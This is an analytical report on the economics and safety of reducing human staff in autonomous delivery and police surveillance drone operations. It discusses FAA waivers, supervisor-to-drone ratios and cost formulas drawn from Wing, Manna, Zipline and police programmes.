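# Removing human operators from delivery and surveillance drones: the economic pressure and the effect on safety

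## What do the people behind an autonomous drone do?

A delivery or surveillance drone is a small aircraft, usually electric, that carries a parcel or a camera and has nobody on board. In many of the drones that companies and police forces now fly, software picks the route, maintains the height and brings the aircraft home, and on most flights nobody touches the controls. People still load the parcels, watch the map or the video, and repair the motors.

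Companies want fewer of these people per flight because their wages can be the largest expense on a short flight with a cheap cargo. Regulators, however, have long relied on the same people to keep drones away from other aircraft and from bystanders. Judging how much money a staff cut saves, and how much safety, if any, it gives up, requires knowing what those people were doing.

### A delivery

Wing, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs one of the more automated delivery services. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, described a Wing flight step by step in its review of the company's plans for Houston, *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026). The drones are kept in "nests", fenced-off areas of shopping-centre car parks that hold up to 24 aircraft each. Early in the morning,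 every drone rises to about six feet and hovers for about a minute to test its systems. When an order arrives, software assigns a drone and plans a route clear of other flights. The drone rises to 23 feet, hovers there for half a minute to collect its package, then cruises at 150 to 300 feet and 59 miles an hour. Over the customer's yard it descends to 23 feet, lowers the package on a line, and flies back to a pad that recharges it wirelessly. Customers live within six miles of the nest, so even the longest trip should take about a quarter of an hour.

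A reporter for Flying's *How It's Delivered* watched Wing deliver Walmart orders by drone from a site in Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. A store worker carried the order outside, and a loader employed by Wing hooked it to the drone's tether, using a tablet to match the package to the aircraft. The supervisor was in another suburb, about an hour's drive away. A pilot was also on site, but only because a journalist was visiting.

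In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Blanks describes the job of the supervisor, whom the law calls the pilot in command, from the company's point of view. The supervisor works in an office and may be watching flights in Texas or Virginia, without a joystick or live video from the drones' cameras. The supervisor monitors the fleet's progress, the weather, other air traffic and the health of the system, and responds to alerts. Ground support staff in each service area do the hands-on work. For example, DroneDJ reports that supervisors check on their monitors that drones have landed squarely on their charging pads, and send someone to move any that have not. Mechanics also have to inspect and repair the aircraft, and their workload depends on the hours flown, however few people supervise the flights.

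The job of loading packages onto drones is already disappearing. Wing's AutoLoader is a Y-shaped stand about ten feet tall. A drone lowers a hook and drifts sideways over the stand, and the arms guide the hook to the package. The pickup takes at most 90 seconds. A store employee still has to latch the package in place, but Wing points out that they can do so before the drone arrives, so Wing no longer needs its own employee there to wait for the drone. The FAA notes that a person can also load these remote pickups by hand.

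### A police call

Chula Vista, a city south of San Diego, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018. UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista’s Drone Program*, a newspaper report from mid-2026, describes a current flight. At headquarters, a sergeant and an officer who flies the drones sit before a wall of monitors and listen to live 911 calls, while a map marks the caller's location. The pilot can launch a drone from a rooftop before a dispatcher has assigned the call to a patrol car, and the video goes straight to officers' phones and car computers. The unit consists of a lieutenant, the sergeant and two full-time pilots, one for Monday to Thursday and one for the weekend.

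The pilot of a police drone also analyzes the video, judging, for example, whether someone is holding a gun or a phone and whether the officers on their way need to hurry. Some operations give this work to a separate person, and some hand part of it to software. For most calls, a police flight serves no purpose unless someone looks at the pictures, whereas a parcel can be delivered without anyone watching. Automating the flying therefore frees less of a police pilot's time than of a delivery supervisor's.

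Chula Vista once needed more people for the same job. Police1's *Deploying a drone as a first responder*, by the retired captain who devised the programme, describes the early crew. An officer called the teleoperator flew the drone over the internet, by dropping a pin on a map or using a keyboard and mouse. A licensed pilot on each of two rooftops swapped batteries, prepared the launch, watched the surrounding sky, and took over the controls if a crewed aircraft came near or something went wrong. With that crew, the department could afford one 40-hour shift a week. POLICE Magazine reported that when the programme grew to four rooftops, it had a civilian pilot on every one. A single officer indoors could choose which drone to send, but each new launch site still required paying another pilot.

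### Why labour grew with every flight

Those rooftop pilots were there largely because of Part 107, the FAA's 2016 rules for small commercial drones. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a network of visual observers must keep the aircraft in uninterrupted view, which is called flight within visual line of sight. A visual observer is a person posted outdoors to watch the drone or the sky around it. Flight in which nobody on the ground keeps the drone in view is called "beyond visual line of sight", or BVLOS, and under Part 107 it needs an individual waiver. A typical waiver suspends two clauses, the one on line of sight and the one on what an observer must be able to see.

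Part 107 also restricts one pilot from controlling several drones at once. These rules were reasonable in 2016, when the usual commercial drone was a camera on a short flight over a building site or a wedding. People on the ground could see an approaching helicopter, which early drones could not detect. But the rules meant that operators needed more pilots to fly more drones at once, and more observers to cover longer routes. Suppose one observer could follow Wing's smaller Houston drone, which is under five feet across, along two miles of route, which is probably generous. A six-mile delivery would then need three observers as well as the pilot.

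Visual observers were the first people to be removed from drone operations. In January 2025 the police of Elk Grove, California, received permission to fly drones across the whole city without observers, according to POLICE Magazine's *California Agency Receives Permission for Citywide DFR Program* (2025). The department instead uses detect-and-avoid technology, which finds other aircraft and keeps the drone clear of them. Many other departments rely partly on flying where crewed aircraft seldom go. DroneXL (2026) reports that more than 1,100 US public safety organisations hold waivers for flights at or below 200 feet, or within 50 feet of a structure. Their drones also receive ADS-B, the radio signal that many, but not all, aircraft use to broadcast their position. In the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, an agency official describes the change as "in some cases replacing a visual observer with technology".

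Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in August 2025, would make flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) routine and redefine the jobs of the people who oversee it. At the start of December 2026, the rule was not yet in force and its final text was still under federal review (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

### Flying, watching, and not watching

People use "autonomous" for three different arrangements. In the first, a person flies the drone, perhaps with a lot of help from software. In the second, software flies it while a person watches and can intervene. In the third, nobody watches the flight, though someone may be on call or get an alarm if it goes wrong. The arrangement depends on more than the equipment. Chula Vista owns a drone-in-a-box that can launch, navigate and return on its own, but an officer can still watch it do so.

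The attention each flight gets falls gradually as the number of drones per supervisor rises. This is the number of drones in the air for which one person is responsible, written 1:20 for twenty. If a delivery flight lasts ten minutes and the supervisor splits their attention evenly, each flight gets ten minutes of attention at 1:1, thirty seconds at 1:20 and six seconds at 1:100. Checking the weather and air traffic leaves even less. All of these flights nominally have a supervisor, but at some point as the ratio rises, that person stops watching individual flights and starts watching the system as a whole. Blanks says nearly as much of Wing, where individual flights "do not require human interaction" and the supervisor oversees whole service areas.

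"Removing the operator" usually means having one person fly more drones. In March 2026, twelve public safety agencies, including New York's police, got permission for one pilot to fly up to four drones made by the US company Skydio. Two other organisations already had this permission, but earlier waivers for flying beyond visual line of sight had generally required a pilot for each drone. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six* describes a similar waiver in private security, for Sunflower Labs, whose drones guard commercial, industrial and residential property. According to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, the FAA had approved one pilot for several aircraft in some delivery and farm work before it was ready to do so generally for police.

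Wing's Houston plans show why delivery companies care so much about the number of drones per pilot. The plans allow for up to 75 nests, each handling up to 400 deliveries a day, or 30,000 a day in total, though the company expects to start far lower. With ten-minute flights spread over a fifteen-hour day, about 330 drones would be in the air at any moment. That would require about 330 pilots on duty at one pilot per drone, or 17 at one pilot per 20 drones.

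The same arithmetic suggests why companies seldom need to remove every supervisor. Moving from 1:1 to 1:4 frees three quarters of the supervisors' time. Moving from 1:20 to 1:40 frees another 2.5% of the original amount, and dismissing everyone who is left frees only 2.5% more. Companies save this much only if supervisors are fully occupied. A supervisor who is permitted to oversee twenty drones but has three in the air on a rainy day is working at 1:3, and costs the same as on a busy day. The wage cost per flight therefore depends on the number of drones actually flown, which can be far below the number permitted.

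### What a supervisor can command

Julie Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University worked with Wing to test its fleet supervisors in a simulator. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports that these supervisors can essentially do two things. They can pause the system, so that no more drones leave on deliveries, or they can issue a "land now" command, but they do not take over the controls of a drone that gets into trouble. They use "land now" very rarely, and the researchers left it out of their trials.

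Supervisors usually intervene by pausing new launches. Their instructions in the trials were to pause if a crewed aircraft was below a set height and had entered, or was heading for, an inner circle on the traffic display. The researchers also expected them to pause when a weather report turned bad. Drones already in the air carry on under their own software during a pause unless the supervisor orders them down. Neither command lets a supervisor steer a drone around a helicopter.

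Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* describes the work of a police pilot with four drones as less "hands-on flight control" and more "orchestration". The pilot can still take manual control of any one drone with a single click, and can order all four at once to pause, descend, or return and land if a low-flying aircraft appears. A drone heads back by itself if its battery runs low or it loses its radio link, and automatically releases a parachute if it goes out of control.

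DroneXL concludes that an emergency on one drone does not reduce the pilot's awareness of the others, because these responses work separately on each aircraft. That does not seem to follow. Separate software keeps a fault in one drone from spreading to the others, but it does not let the pilot watch all of them at once. While the pilot is flying one drone by hand, nobody is watching the other three, which are temporarily in the third arrangement.

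Wing's supervisors cannot be distracted in that way, since they do not fly the drones. For the same reason, they can help only by noticing something the software has missed or mishandled, early enough for a pause or a landing to make a difference.

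## How much of the cost of a drone delivery is labour?

If every drone has its own pilot, wages make up nearly the whole cost of a delivery. McKinsey's *Drones take to the sky, potentially disrupting last-mile delivery*, published in January 2023, estimates the direct operating cost of delivering a single package at about $13.50, with labour accounting for "up to 95 percent". That cost includes labour, energy, aircraft, maintenance and insurance, but not company overheads. At the time, most countries let a person fly only one drone at once and required a visual observer to watch the airspace, though one person could sometimes do both jobs.

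If an employee costs $30 an hour, an illustrative figure also used in later calculations, 95% of $13.50 pays for about 26 minutes of one person's time, or 13 minutes each from a pilot and an observer. A trip of up to five miles could easily take that long, counting preparation and the flight back, so the labour share seems plausible even though the flight itself lasts only a few minutes.

McKinsey's *Two if by land, one if by drone* compared the cost of carrying a six-inch cube up to five miles by drone, car and van, all with human operators. The drone delivery cost $13.50, more than the $9 to $11 that DroneXL (2026), citing McKinsey, gives for a car or van making the trip with one parcel. McKinsey expected the drone's cost to fall to between $1.50 and $2 if one person could manage 20 drones. That would be cheaper per package than an electric car delivering five packages, and about the same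 as a van delivering 100 in one round.

### Most of the saving comes early

The effect of staffing on cost fits in one line. Let L be the labour cost of a delivery with one person per drone, K all the other costs, and N the number of drones per supervisor. Then:

cost(N) = L/N + K

Taking McKinsey's 95% at face value, L is $12.83 and K is $0.67.

| Drones in the air per supervisor | Wages per delivery | Total per delivery | Share of labour cost saved |
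|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.83 | $13.50 | none |
| 5 | $2.57 | $3.24 | 80% |
| 6 | $2.14 | $2.81 | 83% |
| 20 | $0.64 | $1.32 | 95% |
| 50 | $0.26 | $0.93 | 98% |
| No supervisor | $0 | $0.67 | 100% |

(One total differs by a cent from the sum of its parts because of rounding.)

Moving from one drone per supervisor to 20 saves a company about $12.18 per delivery. Moving from 20 to 50 saves another 38 cents, and removing the supervisor altogether saves only about 26 cents more.

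McKinsey's figure for 20 drones, which Smart Cities Dive reported as around $1.80, is higher than the $1.32 in the table. This is probably because labour's share was given as "up to 95 percent" and may be lower. If labour were 90 to 94% of the $13.50, K would lie between $0.87 and $1.39, and the formula would give McKinsey's $1.50 to $2. Alternatively, some of the labour cost may not shrink as N grows. If 20 to 70 cents of the original wages went to someone who loads the package, the total at 1:20 would also fall in McKinsey's range. The published numbers don't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters because a company can still try to remove a loader's wage.

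The pilot's share is smaller in other estimates. James McDanolds, who heads a drone programme at the Sonoran Desert Institute, told Robotics and Automation News that replacing 20 pilots and 20 control stations with one of each could cut operating costs by two-thirds. That implies pilots and their control stations made up about 70% of operating costs before the change.

### The people on the ground

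Once one person watches 20 drones, most of the remaining labour is on the ground. *A Sequential Framework for Urban Drone Delivery* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of a hypothetical service in Seoul. It used records from a Korean parcel company and assumed drones would take 1% of the traffic, or 47,674 deliveries a month. Each flight needed four minutes of a ground worker's time for handling the cargo, swapping the battery and checking the drone. Each hub also had one more person on duty for management and support.

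A delivery cost $1.18 with a single hub for the whole city and $2.20 with four hubs. The four-hub fleet made shorter trips with lighter drones and used 13% less energy, but the extra rent and staff cost far more than the electricity saved. Based on the study's inputs, ground staff account for about 43% of the operating cost with one hub and 59% with four.

Nam and colleagues counted no remote supervisors, but the cost of adding them can be estimated from the study's figures. The one-hub service keeps nearly all of its 20 drones in the air through an 18-hour day. At the study's wage of $8.85 an hour, which is the Korean minimum plus an allowance for paid rest days, one supervisor per drone would add about $2 to each delivery. One supervisor for all 20 would add 10 cents. The ground staff who load the drones already cost 50 cents per delivery. A supervisor would presumably earn more than the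 minimum wage, but even at triple the pay, one person supervising 20 drones would cost less per delivery than the ground staff.

These totals are probably too low for a real service because Nam and colleagues left out the cost of the aircraft, insurance and air traffic fees, and assumed the drones could fly in straight lines across the city. They cite two earlier academic estimates, €0.40 to €2.51 to deliver a meal and €4.17 to deliver a parcel, which covered different sets of costs.

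The Dublin company Manna delivers takeaway food and coffee by drone to suburban gardens. Most of the figures for Manna are claims by its chief executive, Bobby Healy. Sacra's *Manna*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts the cost of a flight at about $4 and labour at about half of that, although one person already oversees up to 20 drones. Labour therefore costs about $2 per delivery, three times what the formula gives for the same ratio of people to drones.

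The loaders explain much of the difference. According to DroneXL (2025), one employee can load 25 to 30 deliveries an hour at a base with eight aircraft. At $30 an hour, loading costs $1 to $1.20 per delivery. Manna says each aircraft makes eight deliveries an hour, so a supervisor with 20 busy aircraft would handle 160 an hour, at 19 cents each. If all eight aircraft at the base were busy, they would make 64 deliveries an hour and need two or three loaders.

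Some orders also need a "runner". In *Bobby Healy, founder & CEO of Manna, on drone delivery* (Asplund), Healy says runners walk to restaurants within about 100 metres of the base and bring back the bags. A runner handles 10 to 15 deliveries an hour, which costs $2 to $3 per delivery at the same wage. Healy says that using runners "works financially, but it's ugly as hell".

*On Coordinated Drone-Courier Logistics for Intra-city Express Services* (2025) found a similar pattern for parcels that travel partly by drone and partly by courier. Cutting courier costs by a quarter reduced the total operating cost by 17.8%, which implies that couriers made up roughly 70% of it. Making the drones fly 50% faster or farther changed the total by less than 2%.

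A company that already has 20 or more drones per supervisor would probably save more by removing the worker who loads packages than by removing the supervisor. Wing's AutoLoader, a stand from which a drone picks up its own package, does away with that loading job. But part of the saving is only a cost moved to the shop, which pays its own worker for the time spent latching the package in place.

Companies can also save labour by choosing a different aircraft. In the Seoul study's three-hub network, a heavier drone with a longer range used more energy but needed fewer flights. It cut the number of ground staff on duty from 12 to 9 and the cost per delivery by 6.6%.

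### Permission to fly fifty, orders for six

N in the formula is the average number of drones in the air during the supervisor's paid hours. Wing has approval in Australia for one pilot to oversee up to 50 drones (Warwick, *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*). If orders keep six drones in the air, a delivery costs $2.81, the same as if the approval covered only six. To reach the $0.93 in the table, Wing needs enough orders to keep 50 drones in the air, which is 300 an hour with ten-minute flights.

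A higher limit is still useful when demand is uneven. A service that averages six drones in the air may have 15 at dinner time, and with a limit of six per supervisor it would need two more supervisors for the evening.

Manna's figures show how much the labour cost of a delivery depends on demand. In the Irish Examiner's *Drone deliveries in Cork*, Healy says one pilot with ten aircraft can do 80 deliveries an hour, "if you have them fully active". Manna's busiest site, in the Dublin suburb of Blanchardstown, peaked at just over 50 an hour, enough to keep about six aircraft busy at eight deliveries each. The site made about 45,000 deliveries over 18 months, opening 12 hours a day, seven days a week. That is an average of about seven an hour, fewer than one aircraft can make. The service was growing, so later months were presumably busier. A pilot who watched only Blanchardstown would have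 cost about 60 cents per delivery at the peak and more than $4 on average.

Manna avoids this by pooling its pilots. Asplund reports that they all sit in Ireland and also watch flights elsewhere, including Helsinki. Wing's remote supervisors similarly cover whole regions. Even at its planned maximum of 400 deliveries a day, a nest in Houston would average only four or five drones in the air. Wing would therefore need about five nests at full capacity to keep one supervisor busy under a 1:20 permission, and about 11 under a 1:50 permission.

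A company can't pool loaders across cities as it can supervisors, because loaders have to be where the packages are. On a slow afternoon one supervisor can watch three cities, but the company still needs a loader at every base, unless the shop's own staff or a machine can do the loading. This is another reason ground staff can cost more than supervisors.

Even the largest companies may have too few flights for very high ratios to matter much. Zipline, a US company, has made more deliveries than any rival. Its chief executive says it now makes one every 20 seconds, according to a CNBC report cited by RetailWire. That is 180 an hour worldwide. If the average flight took half an hour, about 90 drones would be in the air at a time, which would need five supervisors at 1:20 or two at 1:50. The real number on duty must be higher, since orders bunch at certain hours, but moving from 1:20 to 1:50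 would still save only a few salaries.

Amazon seems to be further from using its sites at full capacity. Its drone service, Prime Air, flies from 11 sites, according to eMarketer's *Amazon plans sixfold expansion of Prime Air drone delivery*, and by mid-August 2026 had delivered "hundreds of thousands" of packages that year. If the total was 500,000, each site averaged about 200 a day. Amazon planned up to 1,000 flights a day from each of six sites in Florida, according to a draft FAA environmental review.

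More customers would lower the cost of each delivery, whether or not companies cut staff. When Nam and colleagues raised monthly demand in Seoul from about 12,000 deliveries to 240,000, the cost in the one-hub network fell from $1.71 to $1.00. James Campbell, who teaches supply-chain management at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, told Smart Cities Dive that the worst thing for a delivery company is a vehicle "sitting idle".

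Removing visual observers also helps here because it enlarges the area a base can serve. DroneUp, a company that has delivered for Walmart, told the same outlet that line-of-sight rules limited it to about two miles. Going from two miles to six makes the area nine times as large. Part of the economic case for removing observers is therefore that it lets a base reach more customers, which is a separate benefit from saving their wages.

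### Weather, worn-out drones and the price of automation

Bad weather raises the labour cost of each delivery because staff are usually still paid while the drones are grounded. Manna says it could fly in 97.5% of hours over a year of Irish weather, with gusts and icing as the main obstacles. Losing 2.5% of paid hours raises wages per delivery by less than 3%, but losing a fifth would raise them by a quarter.

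The aircraft can add far more to the cost of a delivery. Its cost per delivery is its price divided by the number of flights it makes before it wears out, crashes or becomes obsolete. Healy says a Manna aircraft lasts 70,000 to 80,000 flights. Nam and colleagues estimated a price of about $2,500 for their Seoul drone, or about three cents a delivery over 75,000 flights. Amazon's trial drones cost $146,000 each in 2022, according to the Wikipedia article *Amazon Prime Air*. That would be $1.95 a delivery over 75,000 flights, and more than $19 over 7,500. A company that replaces people with better sensors and backup systems may therefore raise K as it lowers L/N. At 1:50, equipment that makes the last supervisor unnecessary is worth buying only if it costs less than about 26 cents a flight.

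Replacing batteries is another large cost. In Seoul, with one hub, it made up 31% of the operating cost, almost ten times as much as the electricity to charge them.

Engineers add to the labour cost. eMarketer's *Amazon says its drone deliveries will launch later this year*, citing Bloomberg, reports that by 2022 Amazon had spent more than $2 billion on its drone programme and employed over 1,000 people on it. Amazon hopes to deliver 500 million packages by drone in 2029. The $2 billion comes to $4 a package if spread over one year at that volume, and $4,000 a package if spread over 500,000 packages. Manna runs lean bases, but in April 2026 it announced plans to grow from 170 employees to more than 570, many of them in engineering, flight operations and regulatory work (Enterprise Ireland, 2026).

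The same reasoning applies to removing the last supervisor. Suppose a company with 50 drones per supervisor spent $100 million to develop a system that needs no supervisor, including the cost of proving it safe. It would need about 390 million deliveries to earn the money back. If it spent the same amount to go from one pilot per drone to one for every 20, it would need about eight million. Zipline had made about 2.5 million deliveries in total when CNBC reported on it.

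The incentive to remove the last supervisors is weak for today's companies, but it could become strong for a very large one if the industry grows as fast as it hopes. Uber is investing in Zipline with the goal of a million Uber Eats drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029, according to Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026). At that volume, saving 26 cents a delivery would be worth about $94 million a year, and the $100 million system would pay for itself in little more than a year.

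### Burritos and blood

Delivery fees on a cheap meal are far too low to pay for one pilot per drone. In Texas, Zipline charged a delivery fee of $0.99 plus a service fee of 20%, capped at $6, according to DroneXL. These fees add up to $2.39 on a $7 burrito. Amazon delivers by drone free to Prime members who spend at least $50, and charges members $2.99 on smaller orders and non-members $4.99, according to *Amazon isn’t giving up on Jeff Bezos’ drone deliveries dream* (Herrera, 2026). All of these fees are well below the $12.83 in wages for a pilot flying one drone, but any of them except Amazon's free delivery could cover the 64 cents per delivery for a supervisor overseeing 20 busy drones.

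Customer fees are an imperfect guide to how much a company can spend on a delivery, since shops and restaurants may pay as well. Sacra's *Zipline's Scale and Pricing Risk* roughly estimates that Zipline's partners pay $14 to $20 per delivery. If so, they already pay enough to cover a pilot for each drone, though perhaps only while the service is a novelty. Amazon can also subsidise its deliveries with income from Prime memberships and outside sellers' fees.

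The companies' own costs are hard to determine. Zipline's chief executive says a flight could cost $1 at scale, and Healy has the same target for Manna. Amazon's internal projections, which Business Insider obtained in 2022, included a figure of $63 per drone delivery for 2025. eMarketer describes it as a cost, while Molla calls it a loss in *Amazon drone delivery costs customers $9.99 but Amazon a lot more*. On either reading, a dedicated pilot at McKinsey's prices would account for only about a fifth of it, and eliminating every pilot would still leave about $50 per package.

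Manna is the best evidence that a company can make money while keeping its supervisors. Healy says its Dublin site is profitable and that no competitor can say the same. The site has a person watching up to 20 drones, plus loaders and sometimes runners. If the claim is right, Manna could earn more per flight by removing the remaining people, but its business does not depend on doing so. However, a site can be profitable while the company loses money. The Irish Times' *Manna operating losses hit €12.3m ahead of commercial launch* (2025) reports a pretax loss of €12.3m for 2023 on turnover of €20,439, and Sacra still describes Manna as loss-making overall because of its spending on expansion.

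Urgent medical deliveries can justify much higher labour costs. Zipline has flown blood, vaccines and medicines to more than 400 hospitals and clinics in Rwanda since 2016. DroneXL cites University of Pennsylvania research that found an 88% fall in hospital deaths from bleeding after childbirth at the facilities Zipline supplied. Governments and aid organisations pay for these flights. The US State Department has committed up to $150 million to expand the network in five African countries, and African governments are to pay $400 million in fees. Going back from one pilot for every 20 drones to one for each drone would add about $12 to a delivery of blood, which would rarely decide whether the flight was worth making.

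The alternatives are also more expensive. Wang (2015) pointed out in *The Economics of Drone Delivery* that drones carrying small, valuable and urgent items compete with private couriers, who charged at least $10 to $50 even in a dense city such as San Francisco. Even McKinsey's $13.50 falls within that range.

Many medical deliveries are routine, though. The Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group, has begun sending prescriptions by drone at no extra cost to patients, according to DroneXL's *Drone Delivery in 2026* (2026). An extra $12 per prescription would add up to $1.2 million over 100,000 prescriptions, which the hospital group might prefer to spend on nurses. Health services in poor countries also have fixed budgets, so a higher cost per flight could mean fewer flights.

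Medical and food deliveries may share staff. DroneXL describes the argument that a base on the roof of a Walmart can send out burritos all day and blood when a clinic needs it. The food orders would keep the supervisor busy, so the blood could be delivered at the same low rate. The drawback is that a supervisor whose workload was set for food deliveries would also be overseeing medical ones.

### Can a drone ever beat a van?

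Sceptics of drone delivery argue that its main problem is how few parcels a drone can deliver per trip, rather than the cost of supervisors. Wang explains that the cost of delivering a parcel over its last few miles is determined by route density (the number of stops a vehicle can make on one trip) and drop size (the number of parcels it leaves at each stop). A drone usually carries one package to one address and flies home empty, whereas a UPS truck makes about 120 stops a day.

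At $30 an hour, the driver of that truck costs $2 per stop over an eight-hour day, and less per parcel where a household has ordered several things. Wang likewise put the cost to UPS of adding one more package to an existing route at about $2, when the company was charging customers $12.92. The driver's wage is already spread over many parcels, as drone companies want their supervisors' wages to be. A Manna loader who was busy for eight hours would handle 200 to 240 deliveries, at most twice the driver's 120 stops, and somebody else would still have to watch the flights and maintain the drones. The whole Blanchardstown site averaged about 82 deliveries per 12-hour day over 18 months.

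Whether cutting staff can make drones as cheap as vans depends on K, the non-labour cost per delivery. If K is McKinsey's 67 cents, a drone matches a $2 van delivery once each supervisor has about ten drones in the air. But half of Manna's reported $4 is non-labour cost, which makes K $2. At that K, a drone cannot undercut the van even if nobody is paid to load, watch or repair it. eMarketer's *FAQ on drone delivery* concludes that drones still cost more than ground delivery in most situations, and puts DroneUp's price at about $30, compared with $6 to $10 by road.

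The van loses its advantage when a delivery is urgent. Healy says that 22% of Manna's orders in Dublin are hot coffee, which cannot wait for a van carrying 99 other parcels. For such orders, the drone competes with a driver making a single trip, which McKinsey puts at $9 to $11. By the formula, a drone with its own pilot costs more than that, but two drones per supervisor bring the cost down to $7.09. So a drone service needs to cut far fewer staff to compete with takeaway couriers than with parcel vans. The size of the market for such fast deliveries is less clear. Campbell, the supply-chain professor, questioned what people need within 15 to 30 minutes other than food and emergency medicine.

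All of these comparisons assume that a person drives the van. Self-driving vans would also save on wages, and they could still carry many parcels at once. Small pavement robots already compete with drones for some orders. Healy would like to use them instead of runners to carry food from the restaurant to the drone, and expects them to do better than drones at delivering groceries, which are heavy and seldom urgent.

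## What do operators cost in drone surveillance?

By the formula for deliveries, going from one drone per supervisor to 20 saves 95% of the supervisors' wages. In surveillance the same change may save only half as much, because someone also has to watch the video. If each pilot flies N drones and each viewer watches V video feeds, then:

staff per drone in the air = 1/N + 1/V

| Drones per pilot | Feeds per viewer | Staff per drone | Staff time saved |
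|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | none |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 38% |
| 20 | 1 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.10 | 95% |

As long as every feed needs its own viewer, giving each pilot more drones can cut staff time by at most half. Once each pilot has four drones, giving each viewer four feeds saves much more time than giving each pilot 16 more drones.

In practice, the person flying a drone may also have other work. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for police funded by the US Justice Department, describes the two people Miami Beach keeps on duty for its drones. A civilian flies the drone and analyses the scene, while an officer radios the information to dispatchers and patrols. Software that took over all the flying would free some of the civilian's time but wouldn't reduce the officer's work.

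### Police drones sent ahead of officers

When US police send a drone to an emergency call, usually to arrive before the patrol car, they call it "drone as first responder." In Chula Vista, which started the practice, much of the early cost was for pilots on rooftops. *Chula Vista Police Department's Unmanned Aircraft System Program* (Hickman and Jenkins, 2024) describes the staffing in September 2021, when the city had four launch sites and could fly ten hours a day, seven days a week. An officer at headquarters steered the drone, but the FAA considered the contractor on the launch rooftop to be its pilot. The police chief told PERF (2023), a research group for police executives, that by 2023 there were five rooftops, each with its own pilot.

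The department already had a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight, which let its drones go three nautical miles from the launch site instead of one mile. Each rooftop pilot could therefore serve a larger area, but the department still needed rooftop pilots.

Later permissions did remove people from rooftops. In December 2024 the FAA announced that police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, could fly without a visual observer, the first such waiver under Part 107 for a first-responder programme. The Missouri Sheriffs' Association's *Navigating the Latest FAA Drone Regulation Updates for Public Safety* (2025) lists the conditions. Depending on its weight, the drone needs features such as propeller guards or a parachute, anti-collision lights, and a receiver for ADS-B position signals. It must stay within 200 feet of the ground or of the highest obstacle. According to Government Technology's *FAA Flexible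 Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders*, the waiver let Fort Wayne cover a larger area with fewer people. New York's police received a similar approval for much of the city. Writing for the drone maker Skydio, Stoltz stresses in *FAA Issues Revolutionary Approval to NYPD* that New York needs neither observers nor "costly equipment to detect other aircraft".

In April 2025 the FAA began accepting waiver applications by email, with standard checklists, and approved some within three days. DroneXL (2026) reports the FAA had granted 976 waivers for this kind of flying in the previous seven years, and then more than 1,000 in ten months. About 87% of applicants chose to fly at or below 200 feet or close to buildings. The other 13% had an FAA-accepted detection system, which allowed them to fly up to 400 feet. Many departments have yet to use the permission, though. CJTTEC says only several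 dozen agencies have a first-responder programme.

With Chula Vista's 2021 staffing, each hour of drone coverage from four sites took five staff-hours if every site had its pilot in place, four on the rooftops and one at headquarters. With permission to fly without rooftop pilots, and docks that launch and charge the drones, the same sites would need only one officer, or one staff-hour. Both counts exclude managers and mechanics. At 70 hours of coverage a week, the change would save 14,560 staff-hours a year, worth about $437,000 at $30 an hour.

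Operators account for a large share of a typical budget. One unnamed agency in CJTTEC's guide pays about $775,000 a year for four sites, including contract staff. Another pays about $220,000 a year for two drones with software, repairs and replacements, and its list of costs doesn't include a flight crew.

Letting the remaining officer fly four drones would save much less, and perhaps nothing. The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) passed 25,000 missions in May 2026, or roughly 3,100 a year since 2018. AH Datalytics' *Law Enforcement Drone Flight Log* (2026), which compiles records published by 182 agencies, gives an average flight of about 16 minutes. At those rates, Chula Vista would have a drone in the air for about 13 minutes of each hour it covers. Recent years have probably been busier, but the officer still has time to spare, and the department has to employ at least one person.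 Permission to fly several drones helps when calls overlap, but the officer then has to watch two videos at once.

A department with more calls needs more people. In Police1's *What does a Drone as First Responder program really cost?*, Nate Lange, who manages the drone programme in Elk Grove, California, calls staffing the biggest hidden cost. He warns that several docks often require several pilots, especially if drones launch at the same time. He also recommends that each pilot train for at least ten hours a month, or three working weeks a year.

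The drones can also save patrol officers' time. Lange says Elk Grove resolves about 20% of its less serious calls without sending anyone, and the founder of the programme in Pearland, Texas, told the FAA that drones alone clear 24% to 25% of calls there. If one flight in five saves two officers an hour each, a programme with one person on duty needs 2.5 flights an hour to save as much staff time as it uses, and one with five people on duty needs 12.5. Chula Vista has averaged a little under one flight an hour. Its main aims were to calm dangerous encounters and protect officers, so saved time is only part of the intended benefit, but removing the rooftop pilots brings a programme much closer to breaking even on staff time.

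Police budgets don't support some claims about how much drones save. Police in Brookhaven, Georgia, estimate that a drone response costs about 10% as much as sending an officer and a car, CJTTEC reports. That figure probably covers only one extra flight by a crew already on duty. Chula Vista's police department spends $1.5 million a year on maintenance and personnel for its drones, according to UAS Vision, or about $480 per first-responder mission at its average number of missions a year. If $480 were 10% of the cost of sending an officer and a car, sending them would cost $4,800. The department's 46 drones cost a little over $500,000 in total, only a third of what it spends to run them each year, though companies donated some of them.

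### Guards, patrol cars and helicopters

Security firms and owners of industrial sites use drones that wait in weatherproof docks and take off on a schedule or after an alarm. These drones compete with guards. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about $263,000 at $30 an hour. A patrol car adds little to that cost. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) puts the running cost of a surveillance car at about $5 an hour, compared with $50 for each federal agent inside.

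Police drone programs give an idea of what a dock and drone cost. Firehouse's *Meridian, ID, to Roll Out Drone as a First Responder Program* reports that Meridian, Idaho, expected to pay roughly $180,000 a year for three remotely flown drones, or $60,000 each. The two-drone contract in CJTTEC's guide works out at $110,000 each. Either is far cheaper than a guard, but having someone watch the video from a single site around the clock costs as much as the guard did.

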